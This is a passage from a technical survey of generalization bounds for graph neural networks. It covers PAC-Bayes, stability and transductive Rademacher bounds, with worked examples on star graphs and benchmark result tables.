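Removing the square roots gives the feedforward recursion. The readout averages the node vectors, and an average is never longer than the longest vector in it. A GCN's output therefore changes by at most $(d+1)^{(L-1)/2}$ times the feedforward limit.

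### The GCN bound and its feedforward special case

The rescaling step needs no repair for a ReLU GCN, because multiplying by $S$ is linear, and the rest of the proof goes through as before. If every node's features have norm at most $B$,

$$\text{expected error} \le \text{margin error} + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{B^2(d+1)^{L-1}L^2\,r\ln(Lr)\,\prod_\ell\|W_\ell\|_2^2\,\sum_\ell\frac{\|W_\ell\|_F^2}{\|W_\ell\|_2^2}+\ln\frac{mL}{\delta}}{\gamma^2m}}\right).$$

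If every graph consists of a single node, then the maximum degree $d$ is 0, $S = 1$, and averaging over one node changes nothing, so the GCN is an ordinary ReLU network. The factor $(d+1)^{L-1}$ equals 1, and the bound is exactly the one that Neyshabur and colleagues proved. This is the strongest case of transfer so far, because the graph bound includes the feedforward theorem as a special case and edges contribute one extra factor.

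That factor can be very large. The feedforward network of ten rotations described earlier needed about 4.1 million examples, ignoring constants, before its bound dropped below 1. A ten-layer GCN with the same matrices, applied to molecules whose atoms have at most four neighbours, would need $5^9$ times as many, or about $8\times10^{12}$.

### Networks that cannot be rescaled

Liao and colleagues add a readout matrix $W_L$ to the two shared matrices, $W_1$ and $W_2$, of Garg and colleagues' message-passing network. With a bounded activation, these matrices can't be rescaled to have equal norms without changing what the network computes. For example, doubling the input to tanh and halving its output changes the result from $\tanh(1) = 0.76$ to $\tanh(2)/2 = 0.48$.

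Liao and colleagues leave the weights as they are and summarise their norms in one number:

$$\beta = \max\Big\{\frac1\zeta,\; (\lambda\xi)^{1/L}\Big\}, \qquad \xi = C_\phi\,\frac{q^{L-1}-1}{q-1}, \qquad q = (d+1)\,C.$$

Here $\zeta$ is the smallest of the three spectral norms, $\lambda = \|W_1\|_2\|W_L\|_2$, and $C$ is the percolation complexity. The first entry in the maximum keeps the noise small relative to every matrix, including the smallest. The second limits the size of the output. As in the feedforward proof, Liao and colleagues then prove the bound for each value of $\beta$ on a fixed grid. The grid can be very coarse: four points are enough for four layers and 1,000 training graphs. The result, for $q \ne 1$, is

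$$\text{expected error} \le \text{margin error} + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{B^2\,\beta^{2(L+1)}\,L^2\,r\ln(Lr)\,|w|^2+\ln\frac{m(L+1)}{\delta}}{\gamma^2m}}\right),$$

where $|w|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of the three matrices.

The GCN bound contains a product of norms, while the bound for the message-passing network contains the geometric series $\xi$. In a GCN, the features enter once and pass through every matrix, so the norms multiply. In the message-passing network, as in a recurrent one, features enter again at every step, so the contributions add up to $1 + q + q^2 + \dots + q^{L-2}$. Liao and colleagues attribute the series to weight sharing. Sharing explains why all the terms are powers of the same number, but they are summed because features enter at every step. If features entered only at the first step, a shared matrix would give a single power of $q$.

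With this repair, the bound goes to infinity as $W_2$ shrinks towards zero, although the network then uses less information from neighbouring nodes and should be easier to analyse. For example, if $\|W_2\|_2 = 0.1$ in a four-layer network, then $\beta$ is at least 10 and $\beta^{L+1}$ is at least 100,000. A better choice of $\beta$ might avoid this. Liao and colleagues write that there seems to be no general recipe for such a quantity, since it depends on the architecture and the form of the perturbation bound. Each new kind of non-homogeneous network may therefore need its own construction.

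### Comparison with the 2020 Rademacher bound

Liao and colleagues report a bound that grows more slowly with both degree and width than that of Garg and colleagues. For degree $d$ and $L$ layers, they say the older bound grows as $d^{L-1}\sqrt{\log d^{2L-3}}$ and their own as $d^{L-1}$, or more exactly $d^{(L+1)(L-2)/L}$, which is $d^{2.5}$ for four layers.

The comparison depends on how Liao and colleagues converted the older bound. Garg and colleagues had limited the size of the aggregated messages by the smaller of two quantities, a geometric series like $\xi$ and a cap from the bounded activation. Liao and colleagues drop the cap because the update function $\phi$ is often ReLU or a small network with no upper limit. With $\phi$ = tanh the cap applies, and for a fixed percolation complexity the factor outside the logarithm is only linear in $d$, so the older bound has the better dependence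 on degree from three layers upwards. Liao and colleagues say in a footnote that they could add a similar cap to their own bound, but that it would be somewhat impractical and more cumbersome.

The improvement in width, from $r\sqrt{\log r}$ to $\sqrt{r\log r}$, is also limited because the new bound contains $|w|$, which usually grows with width. When the weight matrices are rotations, $|w|$ contributes another factor of $\sqrt r$, so the two bounds grow at the same rate. The new bound improves on the old one only when the matrices stretch a few directions much more than the rest.

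Liao and colleagues also evaluated both formulas, including the constants, on trained networks of width 128. They used four real datasets: PROTEINS; IMDB-MULTI and IMDB-BINARY, which contain film-collaboration networks; and COLLAB, which contains scientific co-authorship networks. The table converts the natural logarithms of the resulting bounds into plain numbers, and all the bounds are vacuous.

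| Dataset | Maximum degree | PAC-Bayes, 2 layers | Rademacher, 2 layers | PAC-Bayes, 4 layers | Rademacher, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 25 | 4,700 | 133,000 | $4.0\times10^{9}$ | $2.8\times10^{10}$ |
| IMDB-MULTI | 88 | $4.2\times10^{6}$ | $1.7\times10^{7}$ | $2.1\times10^{12}$ | $1.0\times10^{13}$ |
| IMDB-BINARY | 135 | $5.1\times10^{6}$ | $3.5\times10^{7}$ | $6.7\times10^{12}$ | $4.2\times10^{13}$ |
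| COLLAB | 491 | $2.6\times10^{8}$ | $1.7\times10^{9}$ | $3.2\times10^{17}$ | $6.6\times10^{17}$ |

The smallest value of the bound is 4,700, for 1,002 training graphs. With the same weight norms, the bound would drop below 1 only at about 22 billion training graphs.

The two-layer results provide little information about graphs. In the paper's definition, all node vectors start at zero and a two-layer network updates them once, so every message from a neighbour is zero and the edges have no effect. Accordingly, the degree does not appear in the two-layer PAC-Bayes formula, but the converted Rademacher formula still contains one factor of it. This helps explain why the older bound looks worst at two layers, where it is 28 times as large as the new one on PROTEINS.

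At four layers, where the edges matter, the new bound is smaller by a factor of 2 to 7. Liao and colleagues write that the improvement generally grows with the maximum degree, citing PROTEINS and COLLAB. The absolute improvement is larger on COLLAB, which has by far the larger maximum degree, but the bound shrinks by a factor of only 2 there, compared with 7 on PROTEINS.

The six synthetic datasets each contain 200 random graphs of 100 nodes, with random features and random labels. Four use the Erdős–Rényi model, which joins every pair of nodes with the same probability, and two use a block model, in which the probability depends on the nodes' groups. On the Erdős–Rényi graphs, the ratio rises with degree but falls as layers are added. At eight layers, the new bound is about 7% larger than the old one on the sparsest graphs and about a third smaller on the densest.

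In all these experiments, $q$ was above 1, so the terms of the geometric series grew. The networks used ReLU for $\phi$, so dropping the cap was justified. However, they used tanh for $\rho$, which acts on the summed messages, so the vector that $W_2$ multiplies has norm at most $\sqrt{128}$, or about 11.3, at any degree, and neither formula uses this limit.

### From maximum degree to the diffusion matrix

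Liao and colleagues left open whether the maximum degree is the only graph statistic that affects generalization. Ju, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, replaced the maximum degree with the spectral norm of the diffusion matrix, $\|S\|_2$. Their theorem covers both GCNs and message-passing networks, and allows the weights to differ from layer to layer.

They also changed the way the proof handles noise. Where Liao and colleagues limit the largest change in any output, Ju and colleagues look at the average change in the loss. For Gaussian noise $\mathcal E$ of variance $\sigma^2$ added to the weights, a Taylor expansion gives

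$$\text{loss with noise} - \text{loss} \approx \mathcal E^\top\nabla\ell + \tfrac12\,\mathcal E^\top\mathbf H\,\mathcal E,$$

where $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient of the loss and $\mathbf H$ is its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights. The first term averages to zero because the noise is symmetric. The second averages to $\sigma^2/2$ times the trace of $\mathbf H$, the sum of its diagonal entries. A small trace means that the loss surface around the trained weights is flat.

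More noise raises this average but lowers the PAC-Bayes charge for the distance between prior and posterior. With the best noise level for each layer, the bound contains one term per layer:

$$\sqrt{\frac{b\,\alpha_\ell\,F_\ell^2}{m}}.$$

Here $b$ is the largest possible loss, $\alpha_\ell$ is the largest trace for layer $\ell$ over all examples, and $F_\ell$ is the limit on the layer's Frobenius norm. With $b = 1$, $\alpha_\ell = 40$, $F_\ell^2 = 25$ and 4,000 graphs, the term is 0.5.

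To get an explicit bound, Ju and colleagues then limit the trace itself. They differentiate the network layer by layer and find that, up to constants, the trace for layer $\ell$ is at most

$$\|X\|_2^2\,\|S\|_2^{2(L-1)}\prod_{j\ne\ell}s_j^2,$$

where $X$ is the matrix of node features and $s_j \ge 1$ is the limit on the spectral norm of layer $j$. The generalization bound therefore grows with the graph as $\|S\|_2^{L-1}$.

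The proof requires the activations and the loss to be twice differentiable, with Lipschitz first and second derivatives. It uses this smoothness to show that the Hessian averaged over the training graphs is close to its expected value for all weights at once. Tanh and the logistic sigmoid are smooth enough, but ReLU is not because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. The theorem therefore excludes the standard GCN, which uses ReLU.

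### A star with 100 leaves

For a network that sums over neighbours, $S$ is the adjacency matrix $A$, which has a 1 for every pair of neighbours and 0 elsewhere. Ju and colleagues show that its spectral norm lies between $\sqrt d$ and $d$. The norm is at the lower end for a star and close to the upper end for a complete graph, in which every pair of nodes is joined. The normalised matrix of a GCN has a spectral norm of at most 1 on any graph.

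The difference adds up quickly on a star with 100 leaves and three propagation steps. The table leaves out the weights.

| Network | How the proof measures the graph | Factor per step | After three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over neighbours | Maximum degree | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Sum over neighbours | Spectral norm of $A$ | 10 | 1,000 |
| GCN | Longest row, $\sqrt{d+1}$ | 10.05 | 1,015 |
| GCN | Spectral norm of $S$ | 1 | 1 |

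The first two rows describe one network and the last two describe another. Within each pair, the values differ by a factor of about 1,000 because of a better proof. The drop from 1,000 in the second row to 1 in the fourth comes from changing the architecture.

One can check these factors by giving every node the feature 1 and repeatedly summing over neighbours. After three steps the hub holds 10,000 and each leaf holds 100, for an average of 198. The degree-based factor is 100 times even the largest value, and the factor based on the spectral norm is about 5 times the average.

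The spectral norm can be the worse measure when a network averages each node's neighbours, which corresponds to dividing each row of $A$ by the node's degree. Each row then sums to 1, so the graph adds no factor to a bound that tracks the longest node vector. But on the star, all 100 leaves copy the hub's vector, so one vector of length 1 becomes 100 vectors with a combined norm of 10. The spectral norm of this matrix is therefore 10, and the bound of Ju and colleagues again contains a factor of 1,000 after three steps, even though repeated averaging never makes a node's vector longer than the longest one at the start.

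The gain also depends on the data. Ju and colleagues report that the spectral norm was orders of magnitude below the maximum degree in measurements on five datasets. The gain is more limited on dense graphs, because the spectral norm of an adjacency matrix is never below the average degree. In COLLAB, no graph has more than 492 nodes, and the largest edge count that Liao and colleagues list is 80,727. Even if that figure counts every edge in both directions, one graph has an average degree of at least about 160, so the gain over the maximum degree of 491 is at most a factor of about 3 per step.

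Ju and colleagues evaluated their bound on COLLAB and the two IMDB datasets for GCNs and message-passing networks with two, four and six layers. Their bound was smaller than both 2020 bounds in every case.

They also extended it to graph isomorphism networks, which predict from the node vectors of every layer. The bound for these networks contains the norm of the average of $S, S^2, \dots, S^{L-1}$. For the star with summed neighbours, this norm is at most $(10 + 100 + 1{,}000)/3 = 370$.

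### Removing the degree for ReLU networks

This improvement does not require the smoothness assumption. Ju and colleagues had asked whether weaker conditions would be enough, and *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Network* (Sun and Lin, 2024) used the original noise argument to obtain a bound in terms of the diffusion matrix for GCNs with ReLU, which is not smooth. Vasileiou and colleagues credit Wu, Bojchevski and Huang (2023) with another extension of the GCN bound that avoids exponential dependence on the maximum degree.

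Sun and Lin follow the Frobenius norm of $H$. ReLU can only lower it: for the two nodes with vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, it falls from 2 to 1.73. Multiplication by $S$ is also cheap, since

$$\|S\,H\,W\|_F \le \|S\|_2\,\|H\|_F\,\|W\|_2.$$

The Frobenius norm grows with the number of nodes, which would normally be a drawback. However, the readout averages the node vectors, and the average of $n$ vectors has norm at most $\|H\|_F/\sqrt n$. The change in the output is therefore at most

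$$\frac{\|X\|_F}{\sqrt n}\,\|S\|_2^{L-1}\; e\,\Big(\prod_\ell\|W_\ell\|_2\Big)\sum_\ell\frac{\|E_\ell\|_2}{\|W_\ell\|_2}.$$

The first factor is the root mean square of the nodes' feature norms, so it is at most $B$ if no node's norm exceeds $B$. For a GCN the second factor is at most 1, which leaves only the feedforward limit. The resulting bound has the same form as that of Neyshabur and colleagues, with no term for the degree. The graph and feedforward bounds therefore coincide on every graph, not only on single-node graphs as in 2020. For the ten-layer GCN on molecules, the number of examples required falls from $8\times10^{12}$ to 4.1 million, the same as for its feedforward counterpart.

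Much of this gain comes from averaging over the nodes. Suppose every node of the 100-leaf star has the feature 1 and all weights equal 1. After three GCN steps, the hub's value is about 5.5, but the average over all nodes is 0.73. A bound on the averaged output can therefore be smaller than one that must hold for the hub's prediction. The approach of Liao and colleagues is looser, but it limits the change at every node, so, as they point out, it extends to node classification.

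For message-passing networks, Sun and Lin's bound grows as $\|S\|_2^{L-2}$ instead of Liao and colleagues' $d^{L-2}$. The exponent is $L-2$ because the node vectors start at zero and the first update carries no information between nodes. Sun and Lin's bound still grows exponentially with depth whenever $\|S\|_2$ exceeds 1, which happens when the network sums over neighbours on any connected graph with at least three nodes.

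Sun and Lin mainly study adversarial attacks, in which someone alters a graph to make the network misclassify it. They let the attacker change the feature matrix by up to $\epsilon$ in spectral norm and rewire the edges in any way. The robust margin is the smallest margin over all these altered graphs. For GCNs, the bound on the robust generalization gap is the ordinary bound with $B+\epsilon$ in place of $B$. Rewiring doesn't increase the bound, because the normalised matrix has norm at most 1 on every graph.

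They conclude that one can ignore edge attacks when analyzing generalization and focus on the optimization error that such attacks cause. This doesn't make the network safe from rewiring, because the theorem only limits how much worse the robust error is on new graphs than on the training graphs, and an attacker who can choose any edges may well make both high. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2026) similarly describes the existing robust bounds as depending on the norms of the learned weights and the size of the allowed attack.

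### A lower bound on the gap

Ju and colleagues also constructed a case in which the generalization gap really does grow as fast as their upper bound. Every graph is complete and includes an edge from each node to itself, so $S$ is a matrix of ones and its spectral norm is $n$. The activations are linear, the node features enter only once, and the loss is the logistic loss. For a suitable data distribution and enough training graphs, with probability at least 0.1 some network in the class has a gap of at least a constant times

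$$\sqrt{\frac{\|S\|_2^{2(L-1)}\prod_\ell s_\ell^2}{m}}.$$

Therefore, no proof that covers every network in such a class can avoid the power $L-1$ in general. But the example does not show that the spectral norm is a better measure than the degree, because both equal $n$ in a complete graph with self-loops, where every node has $n$ neighbours including itself. A degree bound would match the lower bound equally well.

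The example is also a special case, because multiplying by a matrix of ones replaces every node's vector with the sum of all of them. The network therefore reduces to a linear classifier on the average features, with its scores multiplied by $n^{L-1}$. With 30 nodes and four layers, that factor is 27,000. The logistic loss grows with the scores, so its gap grows too. But the factor doesn't change any predicted class, so the gap in the error rate stays the same. A margin bound for this example would also have to account for the margins growing by the same factor.

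### Measuring flatness in trained networks

Ju and colleagues acknowledge that a bound containing $\|S\|_2^{L-1}$ is vacuous for deep networks. They get much more realistic values by measuring the trace of the Hessian instead of bounding it with norms. In their experiments, the Hessian measure had the same scale as the observed generalization gap, while a uniform-convergence bound was orders of magnitude larger. For GCNs and two kinds of graph isomorphism network, the observed gap grew less than linearly with depth, and the Hessian measure followed this trend.

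They describe the Hessian bound as non-vacuous, but it has two weaknesses as a guarantee. The theorem requires the largest trace over the whole data distribution, which can't be computed from a finite sample, and it adds a remainder of order $\log(1/\delta)/m^{3/4}$ whose constant depends on the network. The measured values are good evidence that flatness correlates with generalization in these networks, but they don't certify an error rate as Dziugaite and Roy's numerical bounds did for noisy feedforward networks.

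Ju and colleagues also based a training method on these measurements. It adds random noise to the weights and computes the gradient of the loss, then subtracts the same noise from the original weights and computes the gradient again, and averages the two gradients. Reversing the noise cancels the first-order term of the Taylor expansion, so training minimizes the loss plus a multiple of the trace of the Hessian. They tested the method by fine-tuning pretrained graph isomorphism networks, with five layers of 300 units, to predict molecular properties.

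The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, in percent. Each score is the probability that the network ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 50.

| Dataset | Molecules | Early stopping | Best of five existing methods | Noise method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIDER | 1,427 | 61.1 | 64.4 | 65.1 |
| ClinTox | 1,478 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 80.2 |
| BACE | 1,513 | 82.9 | 84.7 | 85.1 |
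| BBBP | 2,039 | 67.8 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| Tox21 | 7,831 | 77.5 | 78.6 | 79.3 |

The noise method performed best on all five datasets, although on ClinTox and BACE its lead over the next-best method was smaller than that method's standard deviation across five random seeds. It also takes a lot of computation, because each update requires 20 gradients, one for each of ten noise samples and their reversals. On BACE, it reduced the generalization gap most clearly when the training set was cut to 600 molecules, and it lowered both the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian more than early stopping did.

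These results support the link between noise stability and generalization, but they provide little information about the diffusion matrix. The training method perturbs only the weights and never uses $\|S\|_2$, so one could apply it unchanged to a feedforward network.

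## Learning from the nodes of one graph, 2019 to 2026

The norm-based bounds of Garg and colleagues and their successors treat whole graphs as independent examples, but in node classification all the examples come from one graph. Liao and colleagues note that an ordinary dataset corresponds to a graph without edges, in which each example is a node. Adding edges makes the prediction for one example depend on the features of others, which violates the standard assumption that examples are independent.

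### Overlapping trees on a path

For example, two steps of message passing on the four-node path $a - b - c - d$ unroll into these trees.

| Level | Tree of $a$ | Tree of $b$ | Tree of $c$ | Tree of $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (root) | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ |
| 1 | $b$ | $a$, $c$ | $b$, $d$ | $c$ |
| 2 | $a$, $c$ | $b$, $b$, $d$ | $a$, $c$, $c$ | $b$, $d$ |
| Nodes that matter | $a$, $b$, $c$ | all four | all four | $b$, $c$, $d$ |

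Nodes $a$ and $c$ share the neighbour $b$, so an unusual feature value at $b$ affects both predictions. The predictions for $a$ and $d$, the two ends of the path, both depend on the features of $b$ and $c$. If $a$ has a known label and $d$ is a test node, training has already used two of the three feature vectors used to predict $d$'s label.

Such dependence can make a sample much less informative than the same number of independent examples. If 1,000 nodes form 100 groups of ten, and a fixed model is always right or wrong on a whole group together, the sample contains only 100 independent observations, and the uncertainty about the model's error grows from about 4.3 to about 13.6 percentage points.

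### Stability of the training procedure

Verma and Zhang (2019), in *Stability and Generalization of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, derived the first generalization bound for graph convolutional networks in this setting. They used algorithmic stability, which measures how much the trained network depends on any single training example. A training procedure is uniformly stable with constant $\beta$ if removing one example changes the expected loss on any input by at most $\beta$. For a loss between 0 and 1, the generalization gap is then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

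$$2\beta + (4m\beta+1)\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With 1,000 examples, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\beta = 1/m$, the bound is about 0.20. If $\beta$ shrinks only as $1/\sqrt m$, it stays near 5 however many examples there are.

Verma and Zhang study a single-layer network, in which a node's output depends only on the node and its immediate neighbours. They treat each such neighbourhood as one example and assume the examples are drawn independently. As Vasileiou and colleagues put it, the graph must decompose into distinct one-hop subgraphs. On the path, however, the neighbourhoods $\{a,b\}$, $\{a,b,c\}$, $\{b,c,d\}$ and $\{c,d\}$ overlap.

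The proof follows two copies of the network through stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using one example at a time. The copies start with the same weights and see the same sequence of examples, except that one example differs between their training sets. Let $\eta$ be the learning rate and $\lambda$ the largest absolute eigenvalue of the filter, which is Verma and Zhang's term for the diffusion matrix. When both copies see the same example, the difference between their weights grows by a factor of at most $1+\eta\lambda^2$. With probability $1/m$, a step uses the example that differs and adds a new difference. If all the constants for the loss and activation equal 1, the result after $T$ training steps is

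$$\beta \;\le\; \frac{\eta\lambda^2}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(1+\eta\lambda^2\big)^{t-1} \;=\; \frac{(1+\eta\lambda^2)^T-1}{m}.$$

Verma and Zhang simplify this to order $\lambda^{2T}/m$. In the original theorem, $T$ is the number of training steps, but *Rethinking Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* gives it as the number of layers. The proof needs a smooth activation, such as tanh, so the theorem does not cover ReLU.

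### Does normalisation rescue the bound?

Liao and colleagues object that the factor $\lambda^{2T}$ can grow with every training step, and they argue that a bound that keeps rising during training cannot explain why trained networks generalize. They consider the unnormalised graph Laplacian, which has the node degrees on its diagonal and $-1$ for every pair of neighbours. Its largest eigenvalue is at least the maximum degree, so it exceeds 1 if any node has two neighbours. On the four-node path it is about 3.41, and $\lambda^{2T}$ reaches about $5\times10^{10}$ after ten steps.

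The usual GCN filter is normalised so that its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda$, is 1, which keeps $\lambda^{2T}$ at 1 however long training lasts. Verma and Zhang recommend filters whose largest eigenvalue does not depend on the size of the graph, but some of their filters add the identity matrix after normalisation, which raises $\lambda$ to 2.

This reply only partly succeeds, because normalisation removes the dependence on graph size but not on training time. At $\lambda = 1$ the full expression is $((1+\eta)^T-1)/m$, which still grows exponentially with $T$, although the shortened form hides some of this growth. With a learning rate of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, the expression is about $21{,}000/m$, and the resulting bound drops below 1 only with more than ten billion labelled nodes.

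The proof also assumes that the features of a whole neighbourhood have a combined norm of 1, whereas the experiments normalise each node's features separately. In a star with 100 leaves where every node's features have norm 1, the GCN filter can give the hub a vector of norm 7, so the bound can again depend on the degree.

Verma and Zhang tested their conclusions on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, three networks of scientific papers joined by citations. They trained for 100 passes through the data with a learning rate of 1. The gap between training and test loss was much larger for the unnormalised filter $A+I$, the adjacency matrix plus the identity, than for the normalised filters. They also compared the weights learned with and without a change to one training example. The two sets of weights moved far apart with the unnormalised filter, but the difference soon settled at a fixed value with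 the normalised filters.

These results support the advice to normalise, but the generalization gap levelled off during training instead of growing with $T$ as predicted. Verma and Zhang take this as a sign that their bounds are pessimistic.

Extending the proof to several layers means following a change through backpropagation, since the gradient for one weight matrix depends on the others. Vasileiou and colleagues credit Zhou and Wang (2021) with such an extension. Its bound depends on the filter and on the product of the filter with the node features, and the error grows with depth. *Deeper Insights into Deep Graph Convolutional Networks* (2024) also extends the stability argument to deep GCNs. It finds that more layers can widen the generalization gap and supports this with experiments on three node-classification datasets.

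### Fixing the graph and drawing the labels

The overlap between trees matters only if the features are random. In the transductive setting, the features are fixed and only the choice of the $m$ labelled nodes is random, so it does not matter that $a$ and $c$ share a neighbour.

Esser, Vankadara and Ghoshdastidar (2021), in *Learning Theory Can (Sometimes) Explain Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks*, applied this approach to GCNs. They use transductive Rademacher complexity, which El-Yaniv and Pechyony introduced in 2009. Each of the $n$ nodes, labelled or not, receives a random value $\sigma_i$. This value is $+1$ or $-1$ with probability $\kappa$ each, and 0 otherwise. If $\mathcal V$ is the set of output vectors that the network can produce on the graph, with one entry per node, its complexity is

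$$\mathfrak R_{m,n}(\mathcal V) = \Big(\frac1m+\frac1{n-m}\Big)\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{v\in\mathcal V}\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i v_i\Big].$$

El-Yaniv and Pechyony set $\kappa = m(n-m)/n^2$. On the four-node path with two known labels, $\kappa$ is $1/4$ and the factor in front is 1. A class that can label the nodes in every possible way matches every nonzero sign. There are two such signs on average, so the complexity of the class is 2. A class that must give all four nodes the same label has a complexity of about 1.09. Constraints that the graph places on the predictions can thus lower the complexity.

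### Why the VC bound is trivial

Esser and colleagues first tried the VC dimension. In a GCN, the last multiplication by the diffusion matrix $S$ confines the outputs to a space whose dimension is the rank of $S$, which limits the number of possible labellings. For ReLU networks, they bound the VC dimension by the smaller of this rank and the width of the last hidden layer. The width bound cannot hold in general, because a network with wide early layers can produce any labelling of distinct inputs even if its last hidden layer has only one unit.

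The rank-based VC bound is not enough on its own. In a complete graph the rank is 1, but all nodes receive the same vector. In typical random graphs the rank is of order $n$, so the bound on the generalization gap is of order $\sqrt{n\log m/m}$, which exceeds 1 because the number of nodes $n$ is larger than the number of known labels $m$. For Cora, which has 2,708 nodes, the explicit VC bound is about 30 with 140 known labels and a diffusion matrix of full rank.

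### A bound with the graph and the features in it

The main theorem limits the transductive Rademacher complexity of an $L$-layer GCN with node features $X$:

$$\mathfrak R_{m,n} \le \frac{c_1n^2}{m(n-m)}\sum_{k=0}^{L-1}\big(c_2\|S\|_\infty\big)^k + c_3\big(c_2\|S\|_\infty\big)^L\,\|SX\|_{2\to\infty}\sqrt{\log n}.$$

The constants depend on the Lipschitz constant of the activation and the bounds on the weights and biases. $\|S\|_\infty$ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of $S$, and $\|SX\|_{2\to\infty}$ is the largest norm of any column of $SX$.

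Normalisation helps by reducing the largest row sum. For $A+I$, this sum is $d+1$, where $d$ is the maximum degree. For the normalised matrix, it is at most of order $\sqrt{d/d_{\min}}$, where $d_{\min}$ is the minimum degree, and it equals 1 if all nodes have the same degree.

The other norm depends on how the features are arranged on the graph. Suppose each node in a ring averages its own feature with those of its two neighbours. If every node has the feature 1, averaging changes nothing. If the features alternate between 1 and $-1$, each average has size $1/3$, so the column norm falls to a third of its original value. Earlier bounds of this kind measured the graph and the features separately, so they would be the same in both cases.

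However, the theorem does not provide a usable error guarantee. An ordinary Rademacher bound falls as $1/\sqrt m$ as the number of labels $m$ grows, but neither term in this bound shrinks to zero. The fraction $n^2/(m(n-m))$ is never below 4, and it is about 20 for Cora with 140 labels. The second term does not contain $m$. The bound is more useful for comparing graphs and architectures.

To make such comparisons explicit, Esser and colleagues assume that the graph comes from a stochastic block model with two communities. An edge joins two nodes with probability $p$ if they belong to the same community and $q$ otherwise. The features also come from two classes, which may or may not match the communities. Leaving out the weights, each additional layer contributes a factor of about $np$ for the unnormalised matrix and $\sqrt{p/q}$ for the normalised one, and only the first factor grows with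 the graph. With $n = 500$, $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.025$, the factors are about 50 and 2.

Esser and colleagues ran experiments on Cora and on block-model graphs, which had 500 nodes and 100 labels by default. They compared only the shapes of the curves, because the bound's values fell outside the range of an error rate. The measured error stayed roughly constant as the graph grew, and fell sharply with the first additional labels before levelling off. It also rose as the feature classes and the communities became more aligned, as the bound predicts. They suggest that weaker alignment may help prevent overfitting. The alignment result is the most distinctive match because the VC bound does not reflect alignment, but agreement in shape alone is modest evidence for the tested bound.

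### Depth and the course of training

The bound grows exponentially with the number of layers, whereas the measured error rose clearly over the first three layers and then more slowly. Esser and colleagues also analysed residual connections that mix a proportion $\alpha$ of the original features back into each layer. Larger values of $\alpha$ give a smaller bound, and in the experiments they also gave a smaller error.

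Oono and Suzuki published two studies of depth in 2020. One describes how oversmoothing develops as layers are added. The other analyses multi-scale networks, which combine representations from different depths. It treats them as a form of boosting, a method that builds a strong predictor from many weak ones, and gives guarantees in the transductive setting.

Cong and colleagues return to stability in *On Provable Benefits of Depth in Training Graph Convolutional Networks* (2021). They argue that deeper GCNs are more expressive and can reach very low training error if trained properly. With enough data, the test error then depends mainly on the generalization gap, which they bound using each architecture's stability constant. If they are right, a deep network may perform poorly because it was not trained well or because its generalization gap is large, and these problems need different remedies.

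Tang and Liu (2023) account for optimisation in the transductive analysis. According to *Rethinking Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, their bound describes how step sizes, the number of iterations and the network's Lipschitz constants interact with the split between training and test nodes.

### Overfitting the graph itself

In *Rethinking Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (2026), Wang, Bai and colleagues argue that a network can overfit the graph as well as its weights. They begin with Dirichlet energy, which measures how much the vectors of neighbouring nodes differ after scaling for degree. Two connected nodes with features 1 and $-1$ have energy 2. A GCN layer averages their features, which makes both zero and removes all the energy.

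They prove in their first theorem that, ignoring the activation, a GCN layer never has more energy than the same layer without edges. They infer that edges make the training data easier to fit and so encourage overfitting, especially when the test graph differs from the training graph. The theorem establishes only that edges smooth the vectors. Smoother vectors help if neighbours usually share a label, but they also restrict what the network can fit. On a complete graph, the energy is zero and the network can only give every node the same label.

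Their second theorem uses the number of nonzero entries in the normalised diffusion matrix, $\eta_S$, as a measure of structural complexity. For a two-layer GCN with limits $R_1$ and $R_2$ on the weight norms, $B$ on the feature norms and $C_\ell$ on the Lipschitz constant of the loss, the complexity term is

$$\frac{2C_\ell R_1R_2B\,\eta_S}{\sqrt m}.$$

Cora has 5,429 edges. Counting each edge in both directions and adding one entry per node gives an $\eta_S$ of 13,566. With 140 labels and the other constants equal to 1, the term is about 2,300.

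The edge count appears only because the last step of the proof replaces the squared spectral norm of the diffusion matrix with $\eta_S$. Wang and colleagues state that this norm is 1 for a GCN. Keeping it at 1 removes the edges from the bound and reduces the term to 0.17. The proof also sums feature norms over only the $m$ labelled nodes, although the matrix has a row for all $n$, and correcting this raises the value to 0.74. Wang and colleagues call their complexity transductive, but it places random signs only on the labelled nodes, and they use it in a standard theorem for independent examples. The proof therefore does not account for the dependence between nodes.

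The experiments give stronger support than the theorem. Wang and colleagues varied the number of edges used in aggregation for GCNs and two kinds of attention-based network, testing each on three datasets. In most cases, the difference between test and training error grew with the number of edges.

They then built a regularizer, structure entropy regularization, which penalises aggregation between nodes of different classes. It uses the true classes of labelled nodes and the network's predictions for the others. In a GCN, a trainable mask lets training weaken individual edges. The table gives GCN test accuracy in percent. CS and Physics link co-authors, and Computers and Photo link products that customers often buy together.

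| Dataset | Edges per node | No regularizer | Best of five existing methods | Structure entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2.0 | 81.54 | 83.25 | 82.85 |
| CiteSeer | 1.4 | 71.40 | 74.56 | 74.79 |
| PubMed | 2.2 | 79.18 | 79.62 | 79.50 |
| CS | 4.5 | 91.25 | 92.36 | 92.57 |
| Physics | 7.2 | 93.25 | 94.24 | 94.57 |
| Computers | 18.4 | 69.51 | 73.49 | 73.58 |
| Photo | 15.9 | 83.24 | 87.20 | 85.11 |

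The new method is more accurate than the plain GCN on all seven datasets and has the highest accuracy on four, though its lead on Computers is far smaller than the variation between runs. Across all three architectures, it comes first in 14 of 21 comparisons.

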